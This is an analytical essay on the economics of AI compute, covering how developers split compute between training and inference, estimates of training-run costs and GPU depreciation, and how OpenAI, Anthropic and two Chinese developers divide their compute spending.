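The share of a cluster's life that customers pay for depends on how the developer divides its compute. Ege Erdil modelled this choice in 2024 in Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that the company generated about 100 billion tokens (the fragments of text that a language model processes) a day, or about 36 trillion a year. Developers trained leading models on around 10 trillion tokens, each of which took about three times as much computation as a token in inference. OpenAI therefore seemed to use similar amounts of compute for training and inference, and Erdil tried to explain why.

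He proposed that developers can substitute training compute for inference compute, and vice versa. A small model trained on more data can match a larger one and needs less compute to run. A weaker model can also match a stronger one by generating many answers and choosing the best. Suppose that ten times as much training compute cuts the inference compute needed for the same performance to a tenth. A company that uses 1 unit for training and 100 for inference could switch to 10 units of each, reducing its total from 101 to 20.

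More generally, suppose that multiplying training compute by 10^β divides the necessary inference compute by 10^α. If a developer starts with T units of training compute and I units of inference compute, and shifts a distance t towards training, its total is:

total compute = T × 10^(βt) + I × 10^(−αt)

At the cheapest division, a small shift adds as much training compute as it saves in inference, so βT = αI. It follows that:

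training share of compute = α ÷ (α + β)

If α is 2 and β is 1, a developer with 300 units should use 200 for training and 100 for inference. For either use to outweigh the other tenfold, α would have to be at least ten times β, or β at least ten times α. Erdil concluded that developers should spend comparable amounts on training and inference.

Erdil's evidence comes from a 2023 study by Villalobos and Atkinson, also of Epoch AI, which estimated how far each technique lets developers trade compute between training and inference. Training a smaller model on more data can cut inference compute by a factor of about 5 (0.7 orders of magnitude) in return for increasing training compute by a factor of about 16 (1.2 orders). In Erdil's formula, this gives training 37% of the compute. Generating many answers when they are easy to check gives training 67%. These shares use the average rate of exchange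 over each technique's whole range, whereas the formula needs the rate at the developer's actual position. They still support a roughly equal split between training and inference.

Parity between training and inference compute can end when the techniques reach their limits. Once a developer has made its model as small as it can, it can't reduce inference compute further that way, so inference will outgrow training if demand keeps growing. Erdil acknowledged this possibility. Villalobos and Atkinson had themselves written that a model's total inference compute over its lifetime often greatly exceeds its training compute.

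Developers seem to make the exchange that Erdil describes. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, an analysis from the AI safety institute MIRI, reports that developers consistently train smaller models on more data than they would if they wanted only to minimize training compute. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) gives the example of Meta's Llama models, whose training data grew from 2 trillion tokens for Llama 2 to 15 trillion for Llama 3. This shows that developers respond to the cost of inference, but not that they have reached the cheapest division of compute between training and inference.

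Erdil also assumed that developers know future demand exactly. Amodei disputed this in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, saying that a company buys its compute first and demand then determines the split. If demand is too low, the spare chips go to research and the company makes a loss. He too expected training to take something like half of the total, but his reason was that the benefit of training grows only with the logarithm of compute. Raising training's share from 50% to 70% would make the model only 1.4 times as large, which he thought would add little value.

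Another limitation is that Erdil assumes the developer has already decided how good its model should be. In *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, Hao and Merrill (2026) let a monopolist choose its model's quality, knowing that a better model attracts more customers and sells at a higher price. Under their default assumption about demand, the most profitable training budget grows at most 4.1-fold a year. They conclude that actual training compute, at about fivefold a year, is growing too fast.

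That comparison mixes units, because the 4.1-fold limit applies to dollars and the fivefold growth is in FLOP. Hao and Merrill also assume that a dollar buys 1.37 times as much compute each year, so fivefold growth in compute requires spending to grow only about 3.6-fold, which is within the limit. Their default case therefore doesn't show that developers overspend. If hardware stopped improving, the limit would be threefold, or 4.7-fold under their most generous assumption about demand, and spending would have to grow fivefold, which exceeds both.

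Erdil's result means that inference can pay for only a limited part of a cluster. If serving a model takes as much computation as training it, and both use the chips equally well, a 100-day run leads to about 100 days of inference on the same machines. This doubles the size of the run the developer can afford. The cluster then has 1,260 days left, which the developer needs to fill with experiments, later models or outside tenants.

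### If compute becomes more expensive

Dwarkesh Patel's essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site suggests that developers will be reluctant to fill those days with inference. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year, while leading developers' compute was growing about threefold. For both trends to continue, he argues, developers must widen their margins, use a larger share of their compute for inference, or charge customers more because compute becomes more expensive. He thinks they will resist moving compute to inference, because a company that uses most of its chips to serve customers is admitting that further training isn't worth the money. If wider margins alone made up the difference, they would have to reach around 95% by the end of 2027, which he finds hard to believe.

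He therefore expects the price of compute to rise. Spot prices had already risen more than 40% since February 2026. He calculates that if an H100 could do the work of a human software engineer, it should rent for over $250,000 a year, 15 times the spot price. Supply would respond slowly, because part of its recent growth came from chip factories switching production from other devices to AI, and they have little left to switch.

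If each chip rented for $250,000 a year, a 100-day run on the $1 billion cluster would cost $1.6 billion in lost rent, more than the cluster itself. The run's straight-line share of the cluster's cost would still be $68 million, so a forecaster who used that figure would call the run cheap despite the lost rent. Rents that high would also mean that AI was earning a lot of money, so the developer might be able to afford the run anyway.

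A commenter on Dwarkesh Patel's essay argued that it confuses value with price. A chip that does $250,000 worth of work won't rent for that much if competition among many developers offering the same work drives down what customers pay. Another commenter pointed out that the computation needed for a given task is falling quickly, so existing services could become cheaper even if each chip-hour became more expensive. Epoch AI likewise finds that the dollar cost of reaching a given level of capability falls rapidly. That helps customers, but a developer training a larger model than anyone has trained before would still face the higher price per chip-hour.

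Dylan Patel expects a much smaller increase. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview, he put the usual cost of compute at $10 billion to $15 billion per gigawatt and predicted that most of it would still sell for less than $20 billion at the end of 2027. He agreed that developers want to protect training, and predicted that inference's share will fall from about 40% today. He believes this has already begun, because Anthropic has been adding more compute each month while its monthly gains in revenue have levelled off. This is weak evidence, because he also said that developers have been holding back their best models, which would slow revenue growth even if they had not moved any chips to research.

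Investors might object to a developer moving more compute to training. Dwarkesh Patel imagined a developer with 20 gigawatts that could earn $100 billion a year from each gigawatt. Moving another 10% of its compute to training would cost it $200 billion a year in revenue. Dylan Patel replied that developers would accept the loss because they expect better models to earn more later.

If he is right, customers will use less of each new cluster and directly cover less of its cost, but the profits from serving them may pay for more training. He estimates that Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million from a megawatt that costs $10 million to $15 million. Before other expenses, that leaves enough to pay for two to four more megawatts of training. Customers would then support training runs mostly through the revenue they bring in, rather than by sharing the cost of the hardware.

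## Estimates of one run's cost to buy, own and rent

Cottier and colleagues estimated the acquisition cost, amortized cost and rental price of dozens of training runs. They estimated that the hardware that trained GPT-4 cost about $800 million to buy, but that the run used up only about $40 million worth of hardware and electricity, so a forecaster who confused the two figures would be off by a factor of 20.

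### The models and their hardware

They started from a database of 796 notable AI models and kept the 276 with a training compute estimate that came out between October 2015 and the end of 2023. From these they chose the 41 that were among the ten most compute-intensive models when they were released. Choosing the top three, five or 20 instead gave fairly similar growth rates.

They also collected 52 purchase prices and 90 rental prices, covering 24 kinds of chip. They multiplied the price of a GPU by about 1.64 to cover the rest of the server, and then by 1.23 to cover the network between servers. A $10,000 GPU therefore adds about $20,000 to the cost of a cluster.

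Google doesn't sell its TPUs, so they have no purchase price. Cottier and colleagues estimated that a TPU costs between $2,200 and $2,700 to manufacture, and that a GPU of equal performance would have sold for roughly $10,000 to $12,000. They used the geometric mean of the manufacturing cost and the GPU price, about $5,000, which makes Google's training runs look cheap compared with those of companies that buy from Nvidia.

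### How they amortized a run

A chip loses value mainly because newer chips do the same work for less money. Cottier and colleagues therefore assumed that hardware loses value as fast as GPU performance per dollar improves. An earlier Epoch AI study had estimated that improvement at 0.14 orders of magnitude, or about 38%, a year. At that rate, hardware bought for $20,000 would be worth about $14,500 after one year and $10,500 after two.

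They calculated the cost of a run in two steps:

start value per chip = acquisition cost per chip ÷ e^(a × r × ln 10)

amortized cost ≈ start value per chip × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × r × ln 10

Here *a* is the age of the hardware in years when training begins, and *r* is the depreciation rate of 0.14. Multiplying *r* by the natural logarithm of 10, about 2.303, converts it to a continuous rate of 0.322, or 32% a year. The hardware loses only 28% of its value over a full year, because the 32% rate applies to a shrinking value. Dividing chip-hours by 8,760, the number of hours in a year, converts them to chip-years.

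For example, suppose that a chip and its share of the cluster cost $20,000 and are a year old when a 100-day run begins. They are then worth about $14,500. The run uses 2,400 hours of the chip's time, or 0.274 chip-years, so it costs $14,500 × 0.274 × 0.322, or about $1,280 per chip, which is 6.4% of the purchase price.

This formula counts a GPU's age from 90 days after the model went on sale, regardless of when the developer bought it. It therefore implies a large discount for late buyers, but the study's price list suggests a smaller one. An Nvidia A100 sold for $15,000 in 2020 and $12,500 in 2022, a fall of 17%, whereas two years of depreciation at 0.14 would take off 48%. If a developer bought new A100s in 2022 and trained on them immediately, the formula would value them at about $7,900 each and understate the cost of the run by more than a third.

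### What the three measures gave

GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra were the most expensive publicly announced runs in the sample, with amortized costs of $40 million and $30 million, including energy. Across the sample, buying the hardware cost 10 to 100 times the amortized cost of the run.

Renting cost about twice the amortized figure on average. Rent includes the provider's profit. It also covers buildings, maintenance staff and interest on borrowed money, which an owner has to pay too but which Cottier and colleagues left out of the amortized figure. For rent, they used the three-year commitment price by default, even for shorter runs, because providers had quoted them prices well below the public list. The gap would have been wider at full list prices.

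| Measure | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Acquisition cost | 2.5× | 2.1–3.0× |
| Amortized hardware and energy | 2.4× | 2.0–2.9× |
| Rental price | 2.5× | 2.1–3.1× |

The choice of measure therefore greatly changes the estimated cost of a run but barely affects how fast costs grow. The uncertain TPU prices affect the growth rate more. Without them, the amortized cost rises about threefold a year. Cottier and colleagues projected that the amortized cost of the largest publicly announced run would reach $1 billion by the start of 2027. If acquisition cost kept growing 2.5-fold a year from GPT-4's $800 million, the hardware for such a run would cost about $26 billion.

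### Why the gap depends on timing

The acquisition cost of a run depends on how many chips the developer uses, while the amortized cost depends on chip-hours. A developer that trains on twice as many chips for half as long needs twice the capital, but the amortized cost stays the same. The gap also widens as hardware ages, since older chips have less value left to lose. Leaving out electricity, the formula gives these ratios of acquisition cost to amortized cost:

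| Age of hardware at the start | 33-day run | 100-day run |
|---|---|---|
| New | 34 | 11 |
| One year | 47 | 16 |
| Two years | 65 | 22 |

Among the runs whose length Cottier and colleagues knew, the median took 33 days. GPT-4's ratio of 20 is about what one would expect for a 100-day run on two-year-old hardware, if the amortized cost includes an average share for electricity.

### How accurate the estimates are

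Few developers publish both the hardware they used and what they paid, so Cottier and colleagues could check their estimates against reported costs for only two models. For OPT-175B, its open replication of GPT-3, Meta recorded 793.5 hours of training at $2,500 an hour, or $1.98 million. The rental method gave $1.5 million and the amortized method only $0.7 million. For BLOOM, a language model that a research collaboration trained with a public grant, the final run's share of the budget was about $1.2 million, between the amortized estimate of under $1 million and the rental estimate of about $2 million.

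In both cases the amortized estimate was too low. Two small models from 2022 are too little evidence to tell how far off it is for GPT-4, but Cottier and colleagues judge that the amortized cost of a GPU-trained model could be 0.3 to 4 times their estimate, or $12 million to $160 million for GPT-4. Acquisition costs are accurate to within a factor of two, since they don't depend on how long the run took. The 20-fold ratio is therefore rough, although even the top of the range for GPT-4's amortized cost is well below the bottom of the range for its acquisition cost, $400 million.

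### Experiments and staff

These figures cover only the final training run. To include experiments, failed attempts, evaluation and fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), Cottier and colleagues multiplied the final run's compute by between 1.2 and 4, with a median of 2.2.

Their evidence for this factor was thin. The smaller versions of GPT-3 alone added about 14% to the compute of the main run. The BLOOM project used about 63% of its compute on smaller models. OPT's developers estimated their total compute at roughly twice that of the largest run, and a study of Meta's computing found half as much experimentation as training. At the median factor, the final run is 45% of the compute that goes into a model, and across the full range it is between 25% and 83%. Denain and Wu's later work on company spending supports the lower half of that range.

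With experiments included, the amortized hardware cost of GPT-4 rises to about $90 million. Cottier and colleagues estimated the full development costs of four models, including GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. Researchers and engineers accounted for 29% to 49% of the total, counting pay in company shares, and hardware made up 47% to 64%. Sharing a cluster with customers does not reduce the payroll, so it lowers the total cost of a model by a smaller percentage than it lowers the cost of the run.

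### How long the hardware lasts

Companies usually spread the price of a server evenly over its useful life, the period they expect to use it. A 100-day run takes up 9% of the life of a cluster that lasts three years, 7% if it lasts four and 5% if it lasts six. A run on the $1 billion cluster would therefore cost $91 million, $68 million or $46 million.

Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, reports that Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle have all lengthened the period over which they depreciate their servers in recent years, typically from three or four years to five or six. Amazon's annual report for 2025, as reproduced by edgar.tools, gives five to six years for servers and networking equipment. Amazon lengthened the period for its servers from five years to six in January 2024, then returned to five for some of its equipment a year later because AI technology was developing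 faster. In the same month, Meta lengthened the period for most of its servers to five and a half years. According to Hudson Labs, which quotes Meta's filings, the change cut Meta's 2025 depreciation by $2.92 billion.

In November 2025 Michael Burry, an investor known from the book and film *The Big Short*, accused these companies of inflating their profits. He argued that Nvidia's fast release cycle gives its chips an economic life of only two or three years, and estimated that the industry would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Nvidia sent Wall Street analysts a memo disputing his criticisms. *Was Michael Burry Right About AI Stocks for the Wrong Reason?* (Duprey, 2026) reports that Nvidia and the cloud company CoreWeave both defended chip lives of four to six years. CoreWeave pointed to five-year customer contracts and to older chips holding 95% of their value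 on resale. The argument continued a year later, when Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that software could keep old hardware productive for longer.

Accountants have mostly rejected the accusation of fraud. *Depreciation of GPUs* (Usvyatsky, 2025) explains that under American accounting rules, a useful life is a company's own estimate of how long it will use an asset, so two companies can choose different lives for the same chip. Cooper adds that a company that sets the life too long will eventually have to shorten it, which raises later depreciation, or report a loss when it retires equipment early. Amazon took a charge of about $920 million for retiring equipment early, though Cooper notes that this doesn't prove its earlier estimates wrong. But Usvyatsky thinks companies chose the longer lives for fleets made up largely of ordinary processors, then kept those lives as GPUs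 took over. She expects companies that use six years for GPUs to shorten that estimate, as Amazon did.

The chips themselves seem to last. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) cites records from an American supercomputer whose operators physically replaced 0.36% of its A100s and 0.82% of its H100s a year. Google Cloud kept Nvidia's P100 in service until nine years after its launch. Burry, quoted by Webull, has responded to such evidence that "just because something is used does not mean it is profitable."

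Rental prices are a better test of that point. According to Zeoli, an A100 rented for $4.10 an hour in 2020 and for $1.02 to $1.58 in September 2026, while running one costs about $0.40 an hour. A six-year-old A100 therefore still earns a profit, which is evidence against a useful life of two or three years. But its rent has fallen by more than 60%, so CoreWeave's 95% can't be typical of chips that old. The A100 has also benefited from a chip shortage, during which rents for H100s on one-year contracts rose 38% between October 2025 and March 2026. In a glut, owners would probably retire old chips sooner.

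Burry has a stronger case on timing. Zeoli calculated the earnings from an H100 bought in late 2023 for $40,000, including its share of the server, network and storage, and rented out 70% of the time. After running costs, it earns $32,500 in its first year, $17,800 in its second and $14,700 in its third. If it then earns about $12,000 a year through its sixth year, half of the total comes in the first two years.

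This matters for training because developers like to train their largest models on new chips. If they divide the hardware's price in proportion to Zeoli's earnings figures, they charge 8.8% of it to a 100-day run in the first year. Cottier and colleagues' formula also gives 8.8% for a new cluster, although it is based on progress in chip technology rather than on rents. Spreading the price evenly over six years gives 4.6%, about half the cost given by either method.

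The methods disagree because they measure different things. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) distinguishes a chip's historical cost, which companies spread over its life, from its replacement value, the price of buying the same computing capability today. Cottier and colleagues' formula approximates replacement value. A company can therefore follow the accounting rules and still publish figures that poorly reflect the value a training run uses up.

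For a single run, though, the dispute is over a fairly small part of the hardware's price. Even if the cluster lasts only two years, a 100-day run takes up 14% of its life, and revenue from other uses has to cover the remaining 86% of the cost. The shorter life mainly makes that revenue harder to rely on, because it has to come in over 630 days instead of the 2,090 left in a six-year life, which requires three times as much per day.

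### A faster rate of depreciation

Chips have improved faster since Cottier and colleagues chose their rate. Epoch AI now finds that performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023, or 0.17 orders of magnitude. At that rate, hardware keeps 67% of its value each year instead of 72%. The effect on a 100-day run depends on the age of the cluster:

| Age of hardware at the start | Share of purchase price at the original rate | Share at the newer rate |
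|---|---|---|
| New | 8.8% | 10.9% |
| One year | 6.4% | 7.3% |
| Two years | 4.6% | 4.9% |
| Three years | 3.4% | 3.3% |

Faster depreciation makes a run on new chips more expensive, because they lose more value during it. Older chips have already lost more value by the time the run starts, so faster depreciation makes a run cheaper if its chips are more than about 2.8 years old. Cottier and colleagues found the same offset when they varied the depreciation rate. Raising it to 0.18 increased their cost estimates by only 10% on average, and an extreme rate of 0.3 increased them by 30%. Neither changed the growth rate of costs much.

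The change was less even than a smooth rate suggests. Epoch AI reports that price-performance barely moved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. Yet in Zeoli's figures, the rent of an H100 fell by about 40% between the summer of 2023 and mid-2024, probably because the shortage was easing. A depreciation rate based only on technical progress would not include that fall.

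### The costliest runs since GPT-4

Epoch AI lists the training run for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI separately estimated that the run used 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million, about 12 times as much as GPT-4's.

Epoch AI reached $490 million both by pricing the chip-hours at a rent of about $2 and by adding the cost of electricity to a share of the hardware's price. The twofold gap between renting and owning therefore disappears in its estimates. Electricity accounts for about $39 million, which leaves roughly $1.83 per chip-hour for hardware. If each H100 cost $40,000, as in Zeoli's example, that rate would write it off in two and a half years. Cottier and colleagues' formula would give about $1.47 an hour for a new chip and $1.07 for one a year old. With electricity added, renting would then cost 1.2 to 1.6 times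 as much as owning. The gap has narrowed because H100 rents fell a long way from their 2023 peak, but it disappears only because Epoch AI writes the hardware off faster.

The 2.4-fold trend from GPT-4 would have reached about $310 million by July 2025, so Grok 4 was ahead of it. Published estimates have hardly risen since. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg charts the cost of the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database and finds that it rose only tenfold between GPT-4 and July 2026, or about twofold a year. The slow growth may reflect secrecy more than restrained spending, because the database has cost estimates for only some models and developers may have trained larger ones without publishing the details.

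Epoch AI does not estimate what Grok 4's hardware cost to buy. If the run had lasted 100 days, it would have needed about 100,000 H100s. At $40,000 each, these would cost $4.1 billion, or eight times the amortized cost.

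## How AI companies' accounts divide the compute bill

The final training run accounts for a small part of a developer's compute bill. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, roughly $5 billion of it for research and $2 billion for inference. Only about $500 million went to the final training runs of the models OpenAI released.

The totals come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so they include a projection for the last months of the year. The documents list $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research. OpenAI had amortized the research figure over several years, charging only part of that spending to 2024. Epoch AI assumed a two-year schedule and doubled the figure. It combined training and research because OpenAI has not explained how it distinguishes them. If the schedule was three years, the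 combined total was $6 billion and the final runs accounted for 8% of it instead of 10%.

Epoch AI had to estimate the $500 million by adding up the costs of individual models, and GPT-4.5 accounts for most of it. Epoch AI assumed that this run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of those ranges gives about $390 million. At the top of every range, GPT-4.5 alone would have cost $1.2 billion, or nearly a quarter of OpenAI's spending on research compute. For GPT-4o and the smaller models, Epoch AI estimated the FLOP used and converted them to dollars.

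Leaked accounts obtained by the journalist Ed Zitron are consistent with the total. Jacobs's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* uses them to report that OpenAI spent $7.81 billion on research and development in 2024. Research and development spending normally includes salaries as well as compute, so $5 billion of compute fits within that figure.

### Two Chinese developers

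Denain and Wu made the same comparison for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that listed shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Both companies disclosed what they spent on research compute, so only the cost of their final runs is an estimate.

| Company | Period of spending | Research compute | Share spent on final runs | Research compute per dollar of final run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $10.40 |
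| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $4.40 |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $8.10 |

Developers pay for research before a model comes out, so Denain and Wu matched each period's spending with the models released in a period three months later. They assumed low utilization for reinforcement learning, a late phase of training in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks, because the model spends much of that phase generating answers. Their main text puts this utilization at 5% to 20%, but their appendix puts it at 1% to 10%. The lower range would make this phase about three times as expensive and raise the final runs' share.

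MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video generator, Hailuo 02, whose final run cost somewhere between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval from 6.4% to 23.5%. That figure is too low because it leaves out Hailuo's final runs but still counts the research behind them. Z.ai's share is probably too high because the company disclosed only what it paid outside providers and left out research on its own equipment.

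Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend less on experiments, since they can learn from the leaders what works. MiniMax fits this expectation but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle the question. Even MiniMax spent more than three times as much on other research as on final runs.

### What experiments add to the cost of a model

On these figures, developing a model costs four to ten times as much as its final run. Cottier and colleagues had allowed for a range of 1.2 to 4 times.

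The higher multiples probably overstate what any one model needed, because some of the research produces methods for later models or models that are never released. Growth in spending also distorts the comparison. OpenAI's research and development spending rose about 2.5-fold in 2025, to $19.18 billion. At that rate, each quarter's research bill is about a fifth smaller than the next quarter's. If research preceded a release by six months instead of three, the final runs' share would be about 12.5% instead of 10%.

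If the developer divided the $1 billion cluster's time as OpenAI divided its spending in 2024, every 100 days of final runs would come with 900 days of other research and 360 days of inference, which would nearly fill the cluster's 1,460-day life. The final run's straight-line share of the hardware's cost would still be $68 million. Inference for customers would account for another $247 million, but the other research would account for $616 million, which the developer would have to pay itself.

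Experiments therefore keep the hardware busy without bringing in money. They lower the cost that an accountant assigns to the final run, but the developer still pays $685 million for the run and the experiments together. If these three companies are typical, a forecaster who sets a spending ceiling for a whole research program should allow only 10% to 23% of it for final runs.

The same figures are relevant to Erdil's argument that training and inference should need similar amounts of compute. In 2024, OpenAI spent 3.6 times as much on inference as on its final training runs, but only about a third as much as on all its research. Whether inference looks larger or smaller than training therefore depends on whether experiments count as training.

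### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and added third-quarter results on 2 November. Its shares began trading on 19 November, after an offering that raised $81.3 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

Anthropic manages its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", according to the prospectus quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) adds that the company assigns this capacity to whatever work will be most productive. Anthropic therefore shares its fleet between training and inference, as assumed in the argument from shared hardware, although other companies own most of the machines.

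Anthropic's prospectus reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 and earned $16.29 billion in revenue. It also reports a cost of revenue, the expense of serving paying customers, of $2.38 billion. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access to Anthropic's model, Claude, accounted for no more than $640 million of the remaining compute spending, which leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and the company's own use of Claude.

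On this estimate, serving paying customers accounted for at most 27% of the compute bill, down from 44% a year earlier. Training, research and internal use accounted for at least 66%, up from about half.

Anthropic doesn't disclose what its final training runs cost. If they used the same share of research compute as OpenAI's did in 2024, they would have cost somewhat under $600 million in those six months. At MiniMax's share, they would have cost about $1.3 billion. Both estimates are rough, and they are somewhat too high because the $5.93 billion they are based on includes internal use as well as research.

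### Why shares of spending are not shares of computation

A dollar spent on experiments usually buys less arithmetic than a dollar spent on a final run. Denain and Wu point out that chips sit idle between experiments, jobs fail and researchers stop to debug, whereas developers work to keep the hardware busy during a final run. If a final run takes 10% of spending and reaches 30% utilization, while the rest goes to research that reaches 15%, the final run does 18% of the arithmetic.

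Prices also differ for the same kind of chip. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $5 billion, about half of its compute bill, on short-term capacity in the third quarter of 2026, and called it significantly more expensive than capacity under its multi-year agreements. If short-term capacity cost twice as much per hour, that half of the bill paid for only a third of the chip-hours. The split between research and inference would then depend partly on which one Anthropic assigned the expensive hours to.

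Accounts also sort compute by purpose, so the same kind of work can appear in different expense categories. When Anthropic's engineers use Claude to write code, the chips perform inference, but the expense falls under research and development. Researchers also use inference to generate synthetic data and to train models with reinforcement learning. The cost of serving customers therefore understates how much of the fleet's work is inference.

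### How customers came to pay for research

Inference can pay for research while using a minority of the chips, because customers can pay more for a model than it costs to run. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned $6.84 for each dollar it spent on serving paying customers, up from $1.14 a year earlier.

Anthropic also had to pay for sales and marketing, and pay fees to partners such as Amazon and Google, which sell Claude through their cloud services. These costs rose from $120 million to $3.2 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). The table shows how much revenue was left after the costs of serving and selling, with OpenAI for comparison.

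| | Revenue | Cost of revenue | Sales, marketing and partner fees | Left over | Research compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | $1.16 billion | $1.02 billion | $0.12 billion | $0.02 billion | About $1.2 billion |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.07 billion | $7.50 billion | $5.73 billion | −$0.16 billion | About $10.6 billion |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $16.29 billion | $2.38 billion | $3.2 billion | $10.7 billion | About $5.9 billion |

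Every research compute figure in the last column is an estimate. OpenAI's is the part of its research and development spending that went to Microsoft, its main cloud provider. Most of that spending was presumably for compute, and OpenAI may have bought more compute elsewhere.

Early in 2025, Anthropic's revenue covered little more than the cost of serving and winning customers, so investors had to pay for nearly all its research. OpenAI was in the same position throughout 2025. *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company's total spending was $34 billion, which agrees with the leaked accounts. By the first half of 2026, Anthropic's revenue after the costs of serving and winning customers was 1.8 times its spending on research compute.

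Anthropic's customers paid $2.38 billion to cover the cost of serving them, which was cost sharing. The remaining $10.7 billion, 4.5 times as much, was revenue funding.

Anthropic still made an operating loss of $693 million in those six months, because it also had to pay for research staff and other expenses. OnlyCFO's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) recalculates Anthropic's margin, which implies total research and development expenses of about $9.7 billion. The $10.7 billion covered those with about $1 billion left over, but about $1.7 billion of remaining expenses turned that surplus into a loss. The order in which these expenses are subtracted is arbitrary, since the accounts don't link particular revenue to particular expenses.

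The later results come from *Anthropic*, a profile by Sacra, a firm that researches private companies. The figures below for the first two quarters of 2026 are partly calculated from the profile's ratios and half-year totals.

| Period | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of compute | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First nine months of 2025 | $2.5 billion | $4.4 billion | $0.58 | −$5.2 billion |
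| First quarter of 2026 | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $1.40 | −$1.7 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.08 | $1.0 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $1.72 | −$0.6 billion |

Anthropic made its first profit in the second quarter. The company explained that it had bought its computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so the amount didn't depend on demand that quarter. When demand surged, revenue grew much faster than the compute bill. In the third quarter Anthropic ran short and bought expensive short-term capacity, and its revenue per dollar of compute fell. The third-quarter loss is a poor guide to whether customers were still paying for research, because it includes about $2 billion for matching employees' charitable donations. Without that item, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

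Anthropic's net loss is even less informative. It came to $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, but $94.3 billion of that came from a rise in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments. Convertible notes are loans that investors can exchange for shares, so they became more valuable as Anthropic did. Accounting rules treat that increase as a loss for Anthropic, even though the company paid out no cash.

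Cash gives a better measure of how much of investors' money Anthropic has used. By the end of June 2026, the company had raised $141.1 billion and still held $131.7 billion, according to prospectus figures reproduced by the Substack newsletter thezvi. It had therefore used up only about $9.4 billion of investors' money since its founding in 2021. Its compute had cost more than $16 billion in the previous 18 months alone, so customers must have paid for much of it. Anthropic may need the remaining cash, however, because it has committed to about $895 billion in purchases and leases.

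This funding is less secure than it looks from the totals, for two reasons. OnlyCFO points out that models less than six months old brought in over 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter, so the company probably could not keep earning the surplus for long if it stopped paying for research. Research also had a high opportunity cost, because customers wanted more compute than Anthropic could supply. At the average rate for the first half of 2026, Anthropic gave up as much as $6.84 in revenue for each dollar of compute it used for research instead of serving customers. The true figure was probably lower, since the customers it turned away might have paid less than the ones it served.

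OpenAI still relies on investors. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* (2026) reports that the company expected to use up $25 billion in cash in 2026. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that by late in the year it was heading for $45 billion. OpenAI has filed confidentially for its own listing, so its division of compute for 2026 isn't public. Its projections through 2030 assign nearly $440 billion of $665 billion in compute costs to training. This 66% share matches Tom's Hardware's estimate for research and internal use at Anthropic.

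### How allocation changes the margin

A gross margin is the share of revenue left after subtracting the cost of revenue. When a company trains models and serves customers on the same fleet, the margin depends on how the company divides the fleet's cost between the two, and Anthropic doesn't disclose its method.

Suppose that a fleet of 1,000 chips costs $10 million a month and that customers pay $12 million. Serving them takes 600 chips at the busiest hour but only 300 on average, and researchers use whatever is free. If the company divides the cost by average use, it assigns $3 million to serving customers and $7 million to research, and its gross margin is 75%. If it instead assigns customers the cost of all 600 chips it has to keep available for them, their share rises to $6 million, research's share falls to $4 million, and the margin is 50%. Either method is defensible, and the company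 makes $2 million before other expenses in both cases.

Anthropic reported a gross margin of 85% for the first half of 2026. If it had counted another tenth of its compute bill as a cost of serving customers, the margin would have been 80% and its operating loss would have been the same.

A company can also choose whether to treat the cost of serving free users as part of its cost of revenue or as marketing that may win paying customers. The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap* (2025) reports that Anthropic's gross margin for 2024 was −94% for paying users alone and −109% with free users included. Based on the estimates from Tom's Hardware, including free access would have reduced the margin from 12% to 2% in the first half of 2025, and from 85% to 81% a year later.

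OpenAI's margins are harder to reconcile. The leaked accounts imply that its gross margin rose from 28% in 2024 to 43% in 2025. But Business Standard's *OpenAI expects $600 bn in compute spending through 2030 ahead of IPO* (2026) cites a report by The Information that OpenAI told investors its adjusted gross margin fell from 40% to 33%. The two measures presumably assign some costs differently, likely including the cost of serving free users. An analyst could argue that inference was becoming more or less profitable, depending on the measure used.

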